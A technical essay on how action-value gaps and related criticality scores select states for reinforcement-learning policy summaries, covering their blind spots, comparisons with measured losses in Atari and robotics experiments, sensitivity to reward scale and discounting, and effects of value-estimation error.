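The gap does not depend on how often the agent meets a state. Suppose an agent meets a state with a gap of 100 once in 10,000 steps, and states with a gap of 2 every 10 steps. If it takes the worst action 1% of the time in every one, then over 10,000 steps it loses an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the rare state and 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20 in the common ones. A summary ranked by the gap still shows the rare state first.

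If mistakes are rare, the average loss per step is roughly

$$\sum_s f(s)\,\varepsilon(s)\,I(s)$$

where f(s) is the share of steps that the agent spends in state *s* and ε(s) is the chance that it takes the worst action there instead of the best. The importance score is only one of the three factors. Researchers who train policies use sums of this kind routinely. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, for example, estimate how a change of policy affects the return by multiplying the gain or loss from each action by how often the old policy visits the state. The estimate is accurate only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

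Leaving out frequency makes sense if the summary is meant to show dangers, because viewers are otherwise least likely to see a rare disaster. A summary weighted by frequency would show mostly routine states. But leaving it out can mislead someone who wants to know which of two agents earns more. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that wastes 2 points every 10 steps loses 2,000 points, while one that makes a single 100-point mistake loses 100, yet the first agent's summary may look better. Amir and Amir name frequency as a factor that could decide what goes into a summary, but they concentrate on importance. Their random baseline, which draws clips uniformly from the agent's recording, reflects frequency and ignores importance.

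### Dangers with a small gap

The action-value gap misses dangerous states where every action is equally bad. Suppose the car ahead stops so abruptly that braking, holding speed and speeding up all lead to an immediate collision. Each action is worth −100 and the gap is 0. If braking a second earlier would have prevented the collision, the gap was about 100 then, so the score marks the last moment when the choice mattered. A clip that continues past this moment may also show the crash. But if another vehicle comes through the central barrier without warning, the agent's choice never mattered, and the score doesn't mark the event.

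The value of the state can reveal such cases. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) looks for conditions from which a patient will have a bad outcome whatever the treatment. It uses a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and learns the best value that any sequence of treatments could reach. In a dead end, this value is exactly −1. The negated Q-value of a treatment is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that is still achievable after giving it. A policy summary could borrow the idea with almost no extra computation, since the highest Q-value in each state is already used to calculate the gap. It could list states where even the highest value is very low in a separate section.

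A state can also look like a dead end because the agent doesn't know the way out. Suppose a car on ice can avoid a barrier by steering gently for two seconds, but the agent's policy always brakes hard after the first second and skids. Whatever the agent does first, it hits the barrier, so the gap is close to zero even if its Q-values are exactly right. A better policy would have a large gap in the same state. The score can therefore miss the situations the agent handles worst. Using the values of an optimal policy would solve this. Grushin and colleagues considered such a definition but rejected it as impractical because one would first have to find an optimal or nearly optimal policy.

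The action-value gap can miss states where harm takes several mistakes in a row. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane is three steps of bad steering away from a barrier, and each step off-centre loses 1 point. The gap in the middle is only about 1, because the policy steers back immediately after one bad step. It reaches about 100 only after two bad steps, when the next would hit the barrier. An agent that never leaves the middle never visits that state, so its recording doesn't show that three bad steps in a row would be a disaster. The danger is real if mistakes come in runs, for example because a camera misreads the lane markings for a second.

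*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* adds up the criticality of consecutive states, because a stretch of decisions can matter a great deal even if no single one is above a threshold. Its learning method uses the running total to decide how many steps ahead to look when updating a Q-value. A summary could use a similar total to include long stretches of moderately important decisions. This would not help with the lane, though, because each term is still calculated as if the policy repairs one mistake before the next one occurs.

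**Small errors at delicate moments.** The gap includes every available action, however unlikely. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, study robots that learn by copying demonstrations, and whose typical error is a slightly inaccurate movement. They keep the robot's policy fixed and train a second program to make it fail by adding small disturbances to its movements. In a task where a simulated robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, a disturbance can be at most 0.2 along each axis, on a scale from −1 to 1. A state's score is how much the worst disturbance within the limit raises the estimated chance of failure, compared with the demonstrator's own movement:

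$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}(s, a_E + \delta) - \bar{Q}(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's movement, δ is the disturbance, and $\bar{Q}$ is a value that is higher when failure is more likely. The program learns $\bar{Q}$ while it keeps disturbing the robot, so the score, unlike the best-worst gap, accounts for later small errors.

In a demonstration of the hammer task, this score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. The gripper hasn't made contact yet, but a small error at this point produces a bad grip and the hammer falls. The best-mean gap and the variance of the Q-values peaked later, during contact. Ciftci and colleagues did not test the best-worst gap. With correct Q-values, that gap is at least as large as the value lost through the worst small error, because it covers small errors as well as large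 ones. It may still rank the alignment below states where only a wild movement does damage. The comparison of peaks rests on a single plotted demonstration, but policies trained with extra weight on the states this score picked out also did better than those trained with the other measures.

**Harm that the reward function leaves out.** The example car gets no penalty for driving through a red light at an empty crossing. Driving through is therefore the highest-value action, and the gap is about 1, as on the open road. Any score built from Q-values can miss such states, and so can the entropy of a policy trained on the same rewards.

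Discounting has a similar effect on harm that comes late. With γ = 0.9, a loss 44 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its size, and with γ = 0.99 the same is true after 459 steps. If an agent running a machine makes a careless choice that causes a breakdown a thousand steps later, the breakdown will hardly affect the gap.

### Comparing the scores with measured losses

The gap is a prediction of what a mistake would cost, and a simulator can measure the cost directly. In symbols, Grushin and colleagues' true criticality of a moment *t* is

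$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{policy}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid n \text{ random actions from } t, \text{ then policy}]$$

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) compares quick scores such as the gap, which it calls proxy criticality, with the effect of taking *n* random actions. A random action may be the one the agent would have taken anyway, so *n* random actions contain somewhat fewer than *n* mistakes. The paper still doesn't use the worst action instead, because only the agent's own policy could identify it, and that policy may have undetected flaws.

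The experiments used two Atari games. In Pong the agents were nearly perfect, with average scores between 20 and the maximum of 21, while in Beamrider they had intermediate skill. Each game had one agent trained with APE-X, which learns Q-values, and one trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The proxy for APE-X was the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. For A3C it was the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability. That difference is proportional to a gap in soft Q-values for a fully trained maximum-entropy policy, but not necessarily for an A3C agent, so only the APE-X results test the action-value gap directly.

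For each agent, Grushin and colleagues collected 1,000 moments, each from a separate game. They replaced 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive actions with random ones and repeated each trial until the average loss was accurate to about 0.2 with 95% confidence. Because most moments in a game have a very low proxy score, they drew only half of the moments at random and chose the other half to cover the whole range of scores.

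They call the relationship between the proxy and the true criticality weak and noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action made little difference unless the proxy was above 5. Even at the highest scores in the data, many moments were false alarms, with a true criticality of about 0 when four or fewer actions were random.

In Pong, the loss did not rise steadily with the importance score. With four random actions, the A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of moments with scores between 4 and 8, so a ranking by score could put some of them below moments that matter less. This happened even though the agent wins almost every point, so playing well does not guarantee a reliable importance score.

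More random actions did not always cause larger losses. For the APE-X agent in Pong, 32 random actions often did less damage than 16. Grushin and colleagues found that random actions could temporarily disrupt the agent's play even after they ended, so that it lost a second point. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

Two features of the test limit what it implies for summaries. First, Grushin and colleagues removed the 5% of moments with the highest proxy scores before analysing the data, because these were too sparse to give reliable curves. A five-clip summary consists of such moments. Second, random actions understate the loss from mistakes that all go in the same direction. In the lane example, a car that steers left, right or straight on at random has a 1 in 27 chance of moving towards the barrier three steps in a row, so the expected loss from a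 collision is only about 3.7. If a camera misread the lane for three steps, the loss would be the full 100.

### Safety margins

Grushin and colleagues argue that a noisy score can still be useful if users know how far to trust it. They turn the score into a safety margin, the largest number *n* of random actions the agent can take without its expected loss exceeding a tolerance ζ chosen by the user. For each proxy score and each *n*, they find the loss that 95% of the sampled moments stay below. The margin is the largest *n* for which this loss, and the loss for every smaller *n* tested, is within the tolerance. They store the margins in a table, so a running agent needs only its current score to look up its margin.

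A weak proxy makes the margins smaller than necessary. If some moments with a low score are dangerous, the 95% bound has to allow for them, so safe moments with the same score get a small margin too. The bounds held up well on 200 held-out moments per agent. In the worst of the 24 combinations of game, agent and *n*, the loss exceeded the bound in 7% of cases, against a target of 5%.

The margins shrank before the agent lost its ship in Beamrider. The table shows averages over 100 games, in numbers of random actions.

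| Agent | Tolerated loss | Margin over the whole game | Margin one step before destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 2.00 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 2.48 |

Grushin and colleagues also checked how high the proxy was just before the ship was destroyed. It was among the top 5% of all scores in 22% of cases for APE-X and 47% for A3C. Both figures would be about 5% if the score had no connection with destruction, so the score is informative. But a viewer who looked only at the top 5% of moments would still miss 78% of the APE-X agent's losses and 53% of the A3C agent's, and a five-clip summary covers far less than 5% of a long recording. The higher figure, 47%, is also for the log-probability score, not the gap in Q-values.

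Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This assumes that a person could still save the ship one step before it is destroyed. That is doubtful in a fast game, and by then the loss may already be unavoidable.

### When the agent's own choice is the mistake

True criticality compares random actions with what the agent would have done, so it is low when the agent's own choice is fatal. For the car behind the braking car, braking is worth 1.71, holding speed −89 and speeding up −100, so a random action is worth −62.4 on average. If the agent mistakenly holds its speed, the true criticality for one action is −89 − (−62.4) = −26.6, which is negative because choosing at random would be better. The best-worst gap between the true values is still 101.71, since it doesn't depend on which action the agent takes.

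An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value chooses a fatal action over a safer one only if its estimates rank the two wrongly, but the gap between those estimates may still be large. Grushin and colleagues reason that the agent chose the fatal action because it had worked well in similar situations. If the choice mattered in those situations, the network will have learned a large difference between the actions' values and will carry that difference over to the new situation. The score then correctly marks the state as high-stakes, even though the network ranks the wrong action highest.

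Such a moment is a false positive under the definition, with a high proxy and a low true criticality, but it is one of the most valuable clips to include in a policy summary. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for a definition of true criticality that avoids it. Their reasoning about similar situations fits the shrinking margins, but it can't hold in every case, since most of the APE-X agent's losses followed a score outside the top 5%.

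### Replacing the actions that a method calls critical

Most researchers compare methods without measuring true criticality. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they commonly disturb the states, features or data points that a method marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A bigger drop counts in the method's favour, while disturbing the parts marked as unimportant should make little difference.

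In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this kind of test to evaluate a method that doesn't need the agent's Q-values or policy. They record episodes and train a model to predict each episode's final reward from its states and actions. The last stage of the model is a linear regression with one weight per time step, and these weights are the importance scores. To test a set of scores, they take the highest-scoring steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to that run, replace the agent's actions with random ones during it, and then let the agent finish the game. A method does well if randomizing the actions in a short run changes the final reward a lot.

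In a second test they recorded 2,000 games that the agent had won, identified the 30 time steps that were most often critical, and made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65 percentage points with *EDGE* and by 20 to 30 with four other ways of extracting importance from a reward predictor. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker, it fell by 35 points with *EDGE* and by 29 to 34 with the others, so the methods performed similarly.

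None of those four methods uses a gap between actions. The supplement to *EDGE* adds one that does, scoring states by the difference between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities. Guo and colleagues tested it only in Pong, with three runs for each number of disturbed steps.

| Steps with random actions | Drop in win rate, probability gap | Drop in win rate, *EDGE* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
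| 10 | 50.3 | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 0.17 |

*EDGE* has a clear advantage only with 10 steps. With 30, the probability gap, a simple subtraction, came within about 3 points of *EDGE*, which has to learn from more than 20,000 recorded games, and did far better than the other four methods. The comparison isn't quite even, because Guo and colleagues ranked the probability gap separately in each game, so the chosen steps could depend on the current state, while *EDGE* had to use the same time steps in every game.

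In the supplement, Guo and colleagues also test whether a state's value can replace a comparison between actions. Choosing the steps with the agent's highest value estimates worked poorly. They point out that this value is the expected return from a state, not how much the state contributes to the result. They leave a test with Q-values for later work.

Two years later, Cheng and colleagues supplied one. Their method, *StateMask*, trains a second network that replaces the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as it can without changing the expected total reward. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. Cheng and colleagues compared *StateMask* with *EDGE*, the value of the state, and the best-mean gap. For each method, they disturbed the 10% of steps with the highest scores. The table shows the drop in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

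| Game | Best-mean gap | State value | *EDGE* | *StateMask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 36.2 | 0.4 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 28.9 | 14.8 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 25.2 | 18.6 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 72.0 | 77.3 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

The best-mean gap beat *EDGE* in three of the five games, though in StarCraft II the 2-point difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. *StateMask* had the largest drop in every game, partly because it learns from the same kind of intervention that the test uses. It also randomises many steps in the same game, so it can detect harm that takes several mistakes. However, it needs a new network, trained in the environment, for every agent. Cheng and colleagues note that it may also overlook important states whose good and bad effects on the final reward cancel out.

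Cheng and colleagues attribute the method in the state-value column to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues, but neither ranks states by their value. The column's weak result in Pong is therefore not evidence about the best-worst gap.

The results also depend heavily on the details of the test. For *EDGE* in You-Shall-Not-Pass, the win rate fell by 35 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment but by fewer than 3 in Cheng and colleagues'. Grushin and colleagues object more generally that such tests disturb only the moments with high scores. The tests penalise a method for calling a harmless moment critical, but not directly for overlooking a dangerous one. They also cannot reward a method for finding a dead end or a moment when the agent's own choice is fatal, because random actions do little further harm in either.

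## How do the scores depend on reward scale?

Q-values are sums of rewards, so every importance score depends on the rewards a designer chose. A gap of 5 may be large or trivial depending on what a reward of 1 stands for. Some changes to the rewards leave a summary unchanged, while others can replace every clip in it.

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number *c*. If the agent keeps the same policy, every return and every Q-value is then *c* times as large, and so is the difference between any two actions:

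$$c\,Q^\pi(s,a) - c\,Q^\pi(s,b) = c\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b)\big)$$

Multiplying the rewards by *c* multiplies the variance of the Q-values by *c*². The order of the states doesn't change under any of these measures, so HIGHLIGHTS selects the same clips. Fixed thresholds, however, have to be rescaled. Huber and colleagues divided the points in Atari Pac-Man by ten for their standard agent, so that a dot gave a reward of 1. A gap of 200 game points becomes 20 in their units, so a teacher that gives advice when the gap exceeds 200 would need a threshold of 20, and a threshold on the variance would have to be divided by 100.

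This reasoning assumes that the agent behaves the same after the rewards are rescaled. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying rewards by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, but an agent in training may not reach the same policy. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, made the rewards 100 times larger in a task with a chain of 50 states and saw no significant change in performance. They used a simple linear learner, and they warn that the scale of the values can matter a great deal when training deep networks. Retraining an agent on rescaled rewards may therefore change its summary.

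### Adding to the rewards

Adding a constant *k* to every reward has no effect on the gaps in a task that never ends. Each return rises by k + γk + γ²k + …, which is k/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. In a task with episodes, the increase depends on the number of rewards *N* that the agent still collects:

$$k\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent collects less of the constant added to each reward if its action ends the episode early. In the first section's example of driving behind a braking car, the agent receives three further rewards if it brakes, two if it holds speed and one if it speeds up.

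| Added to every reward | Brake | Hold speed | Speed up | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | −89 | −100 | 101.71 |
| +10 | 28.81 | −70 | −90 | 118.81 |
| −60 | −160.89 | −203 | −160 | 43 |

Subtracting 60 from every reward makes an immediate collision the best action, because it ends the drive and the penalties. On the open road, each of the three actions leads to three rewards, so adding or subtracting a constant leaves the gap at 1. In Mountain Car, an extreme example, the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the top, so adding 1 to every reward makes every return 0 and removes every gap.

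Designers also add rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Potential-based shaping is a way of doing this without changing the gaps. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. When we add up these extra rewards over an episode, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

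$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be 0 in states that end an episode, so the term for the last state disappears. Every Q-value in a state then falls by the same amount, Φ(s). If the state behind the braking car has a potential of 20, its three Q-values become −18.29, −109 and −120, and the gap is still 101.71.

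The same formula explains why adding a constant fails in episodic tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a constant shift as a special case of shaping. Adding 10 to every reward at γ = 0.9 is the same as giving every state, including the final one, a potential of −100. That breaks the rule for final states and leaves a term, γ^T × (−100), that differs between actions that end the drive at different times.

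*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping preserves an agent's behaviour only if adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't affect the agent's rule for choosing actions. Adding a constant doesn't change any of the measures of spread or the entropy of a fully trained maximum-entropy policy, but it does change a relative gap, which divides the gap by the highest Q-value. In state P, with values of 10, 10 and 0, the relative best-worst gap is 1, but it falls to 0.09 if shaping raises all three values by 100.

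### Entropy and the size of the rewards

Multiplying rewards can reorder the states in an entropy ranking. The entropy bonus of a maximum-entropy agent doesn't grow when the rewards do:

$$c\,R + \alpha\,\mathcal{H} = c\left(R + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,\mathcal{H}\right)$$

The same policy maximises both the left side and the bracket on the right, so multiplying the rewards by *c* has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by *c*.

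Suppose states P (10, 10 and 0) and R (10, 9 and 9) are one-step decisions, in which the agent receives the reward and the episode ends. The Q-values are then simply the rewards. At temperature 1, the entropies are:

| Rewards multiplied by | Entropy of P | Entropy of R | Lower entropy | Best-worst gaps (P, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.10 | P | 1, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.98 | P | 10, 1 |
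| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | R | 20, 2 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.001 | R | 100, 10 |

P's entropy can't fall below 0.69 because two of its actions are equally good and the policy splits evenly between them. R has a single best action, and larger rewards make the policy choose it more consistently, which lowers R's entropy. The entropy ranking of the two states reverses when the rewards are about 1.9 times their original size. A designer who doubles all the rewards makes the less dangerous state look more critical, although the agent's task is the same.

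The Q-values of a maximum-entropy agent don't scale in proportion to the rewards either, because they include entropy bonuses for later states. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, a promising state that demands precision is worth about −0.6 and a dead end about −0.3, so the agent slightly prefers the dead end. With rewards ten times larger and the same temperature, the promising state is worth 8.4 and the dead end −9.3. The gap grows from 0.3 to 17.7 and now favours the promising state.

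*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the training method that Huang and colleagues used, reports this sensitivity in practice. The method had no separate temperature, so the reward scale served that purpose. On a simulated four-legged robot, very small rewards produced a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit them. With very large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and it got stuck because it explored too little. The best scale differed between tasks and was the only setting that needed tuning. An entropy threshold that works for such an agent in one task therefore can't be assumed to work in another.

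### Tuning the temperature automatically

A later version adjusts the temperature during training. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) have the agent maximise its return while keeping its entropy, averaged over the states it visits, at or above a target. The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Because the target applies only to the average, entropy can still be low in a state where one action is clearly better. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern versions of the method usually tune the temperature this way.

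Automatic tuning cancels the effect of reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy earns the most while meeting the entropy target, so a fully trained agent ends up with the same policy and a temperature ten times as high. The ranking then depends on the target. Suppose an agent faces P and R equally often. With a target of 0.83, the temperature is 1 and P has lower entropy than R. Lowering the target to 0.35 brings the temperature to about 0.1 and reverses the order, which switches at a target of about 0.69.

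A state's entropy also depends on which other states the agent visits. Suppose state U, which has one safe action (action values 10, 0 and 0), replaces P, and the target stays at 0.83. At temperature 1 the entropy of U is only 0.001, so the temperature must rise to about 4.4 for the average entropy to reach the target. This raises the entropy of U to 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, U would no longer count as critical, even though two of its three actions are as bad as before.

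Some recent implementations also lower the target entropy during training, as in the version of the algorithm that *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) describes. The policy becomes less random over time, so entropy scores from different stages of training are not on the same scale, even if the rewards never change.

### Clipping and weighting

Changes that enlarge some rewards relative to others can reorder the states under every measure. Reward clipping, which is common in training on Atari games, replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. In Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and the fourth ghost eaten in a row 1,600, but after clipping both are worth 1. Suppose one state is the last chance to catch that ghost and a wrong turn in another state loses three dots. If we ignore discounting, the gaps are 1,600 and 30 before clipping,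 but 1 and 3 after. Dividing rewards by ten, as Huber and colleagues do, avoids this because the ghost is still worth 160 dots.

Many reward functions are weighted sums of several components, such as progress, comfort and safety. For a fixed policy, the difference between two actions is then a sum with the same weights:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(Q_i^\pi(s,a) - Q_i^\pi(s,b)\big)$$

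Here $Q_i^\pi$ is the expected return from component *i* alone. A component with a small weight hardly ever determines which states enter a summary. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses a task in which a car must merge into another lane. The car receives 1,000 for merging, −1,000 for hitting the other car and −10 for driving off the road. A five-clip summary would almost never show the car at risk of leaving the road, because the action-value gaps there are so small.

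Two of Huber and colleagues' other Pac-Man agents show what this does to a summary. One of them received an extra −100 whenever a ghost caught it. At γ = 0.99, that penalty adds about 63 to the difference between being caught now and being caught 100 steps later, so states near ghosts move up the ranking. (If the division by ten also applies to this agent, the penalty equals 100 dots; if not, it equals 10.)

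The other agent was rewarded only for eating power pills, which in practice meant a score increase of 50 to 99 points because Pac-Man always eats at least one dot just before a power pill. This agent gets no reward for eating a ghost, and if a ghost catches it, it loses only the rewards from power pills it would have eaten later. Its summary should therefore consist mostly of decisions about power pills. This helps show what the agent learned to pursue, but a viewer who judges it by the game score will find important moments missing.

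### The discount factor

The discount factor sets the relative weight of early and late rewards, so changing it can also reorder states. Suppose one choice decides whether the agent gets 10 points immediately, and another decides whether it gets 100 points in 30 steps. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 4.2, so the first choice has the larger gap. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 74, so the second choice has the larger gap. The order switches at about γ = 0.926.

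The effect can be strong in Van Seijen and colleagues' row of states. Suppose the only reward is 1 at one end and the agent always moves as intended. One wrong step delays the reward by two steps, one away from it and one back. If the best action leads to the reward after *n* steps of discounting, the action-value gap is γⁿ − γⁿ⁺².

| Discount factor | Gap, *n* = 1 | Gap, *n* = 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
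| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0000007 | 524,288 |

The delay is two steps in every case, but with a low discount factor a summary would show almost only the last few steps before a reward. Van Seijen and colleagues say this variation in gap size is the main reason learning fails at low discount factors. They learn roughly the logarithm of the values, which makes the gaps more even. Anyone summarizing such an agent has to convert the network's outputs back into ordinary Q-values first, because taking logarithms can reverse the order of the gaps. Two actions worth 100 and 90 differ by 10, and two worth 2 and 1 differ by 1, but the differences between their logarithms are 0.11 and 0.69.

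Van Seijen and colleagues also observe that designers often want to maximise the undiscounted total, such as the final score of a game, and add a discount factor only to make learning easier. The gap then depends partly on a training setting that is not part of the task. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pac-Man agents that differed only in their discount factor. The agent with γ = 0.05 averaged 2,754 points and the one with γ = 0.999 averaged 2,608, so they played about equally well. But a 200-point ghost eaten on the second move adds only 10 to the first agent's discounted return, the same as a dot eaten on the first move, while it adds 199.8 to the second agent's.

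### Thresholds and normalisation

One remedy is to choose the threshold by rank, as Huang and colleagues and Karino and colleagues did when they took the top tenth of states. In Breakout, Karino and colleagues recalculated the cutoff every 1,000 steps from the 1,000 most recent states. A cutoff by rank works at any reward scale, but it labels a tenth of states critical even when none are. In a 10,000-step recording of an empty road, where no choice lowers the expected return by more than 1, it labels 1,000 states critical. Huang and colleagues expect people to distrust a car that treats harmless situations as critical, but some of those situations may be in the summary only because the cutoff always selects a tenth of states. Adding a minimum gap in reward units, or printing the gap beside each clip, would reduce this problem.

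Another remedy is to normalise the Q-values. *I Don't Think So* warns that two agents' Q-values may not be on the same scale and rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. If *m* is the lowest Q-value that an agent has for any action in any state, and *M* is the highest, the rescaled value is:

$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - m}{M - m}$$

Dividing every gap by the agent's full range of Q-values cancels out the reward scale, but it also removes the information about how much is at stake. For a car whose values run from −100 to 2.71, a gap of 1 becomes about 0.01. For a car on a road without other traffic, where the values run from 1.71 to 2.71, the same gap becomes 1, the maximum. A single extreme value can also shrink all the other normalised gaps. Potential-based shaping changes the normalised gaps too, because it moves the values of different states by different amounts.

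*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing the variance of the Q-values so that it lies between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that it is unclear where to set a threshold on that scale.

Scores that run from 0 to 1 can also depend on reward scale, though less obviously. Gajcin and colleagues convert each agent's Q-values into probabilities with the formula for a maximum-entropy policy at temperature 1. They use the highest probability to measure how sure the agent is, average it over the two agents and recommend a threshold of at least 0.8. Their task has five actions, so a probability of 0.8 requires the best action's Q-value to be about 2.8 higher than each of the others, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1,000. If we divide all the rewards by 1,000, the largest possible gap is about 2, the highest possible probability is about 0.65,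 and no state can reach the threshold.

The most informative remedy is to choose reward units that refer to an outcome. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, a Q-value is the probability of success, and a gap of 0.3 means that one choice changes that probability by 30 percentage points. In Karino and colleagues' maze, the agent receives 1 at the goal and −1 at a cliff. If every episode ends in one of these two ways and there is no discounting, a Q-value is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of reaching the goal, so the change in probability is half the gap. A threshold on the change in probability has the same meaning for every agent that performs the task. However, this approach counts all successes the same, so it doesn't suit games in which the size of the score matters. Points are the natural unit for those games, and multiplying the gaps of Huber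 and colleagues' standard agent by ten converts them to points. Grushin and colleagues' safety margins convert a score into a number of random actions, though the user still has to state the tolerated loss in units of reward.

### Comparing two agents

Two agents' gaps are comparable if both use the same measure, actions, rewards and discount factor. If one of these differs, it may be possible to correct for it.

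| Difference between the agents | Correction before comparing gaps |
|---|---|
| One agent's rewards are a known multiple of the other's | Divide by the multiple (for variance, by its square) |
| Potential-based shaping | None needed |
| A constant added to every reward | None in endless tasks; in episodes, estimate new Q-values |
| Clipping, component weights or discount factor | Estimate new Q-values |
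| Q-values that include an entropy bonus | Estimate Q-values without the bonus |
| Values learned on a logarithmic scale | Convert them back |

Estimating new Q-values means keeping each policy fixed and measuring its return under one shared reward function and discount factor, either in a simulator or by training a new network on recorded play. The gaps can still differ between agents because each Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first action. That difference is meaningful because it measures how much more reward one agent would lose from a mistake than the other.

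Without such a correction, only the ranking of states within each agent is meaningful. Huber and colleagues could summarize each of their three Pac-Man agents, even though the agents had different rewards, because they selected each agent's states using only its own ranking. Choosing the highest-scoring states across all three agents would mostly reflect how their rewards were scaled.

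## What happens when the value estimates are wrong?

Putting two agents on the same reward scale makes their gaps comparable, but the gaps may still be wrong, because a summary method computes them from learned estimates. The error in an estimate has one part that all the actions in a state share and another that differs from action to action:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + b(s) + e(s,a)$$

The shared part of the error, b(s), cancels in every gap and in the variance, as a shaping potential does, but the other part, e(s,a), doesn't. If the network overrates braking by 5 on the open road and estimates the other two actions correctly, the three values become 6.71, 2.71 and 2.71, and the best-worst gap rises from 1 to 4. How such errors change a summary depends on where they come from.

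### Actions the agent has hardly tried

Some of the nine actions in Atari Pac-Man are interchangeable in many states, so an agent may settle on one and ignore the others. Huber and colleagues counted how often their three agents chose each action and found that two agents were clearly biased against some actions. The network has little data on these neglected actions, and its value estimates for them may be arbitrarily low.

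A wrong value estimate for an action the agent never takes can make the best-worst gap misleading. Suppose the car can also reverse but never does, and the estimated value of reversing is −200 in every state. The gap is then 202.71 on the open road and 201.71 behind the braking car, so the open road ranks higher. Because the lowest value is the same everywhere, the score ranks states by the value of their best action, and the summary shows the most promising states instead of the critical ones.

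Moghaddasi (2026) gives a short proof of why the network's value estimates can be so far off in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. If a flexible enough network learns only from the returns of the actions the agent took, any values for the other actions fit the data equally well. In practice, the network estimates those values from similar states and actions, with no guarantee that they are close to the true values.

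Underestimates tend to last longer than overestimates, because an agent will soon take an action it overrates and correct the estimate from the result, but it has no reason to retry an action it underrates. Agents that learn only from a fixed set of records don't get this correction, so their overestimates can last too. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that maximizing over all actions when learning from such records can give spuriously high values to treatments that doctors rarely used.

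The best-second gap, which Huber and colleagues used instead, ignores the low values, but it misses states like P, where two actions are good and the third is a serious mistake. It also protects only against values that are too low. If three actions are worth 10 each and the network estimates an untried fourth at 40, the best-second gap is 30 when it should be 0. The measure is therefore reasonable for agents that learned by playing, as Huber and colleagues' did, but risky for agents trained on records.

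### Noise, and why a summary selects it

Estimates contain errors even for actions that the agent has tried often. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The true best-worst gap is 0, but the estimated gap is the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which averages 2.06*s* for four actions and 2.97*s* for nine. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists these multipliers. The averages for the other two gaps follow from the same assumptions.

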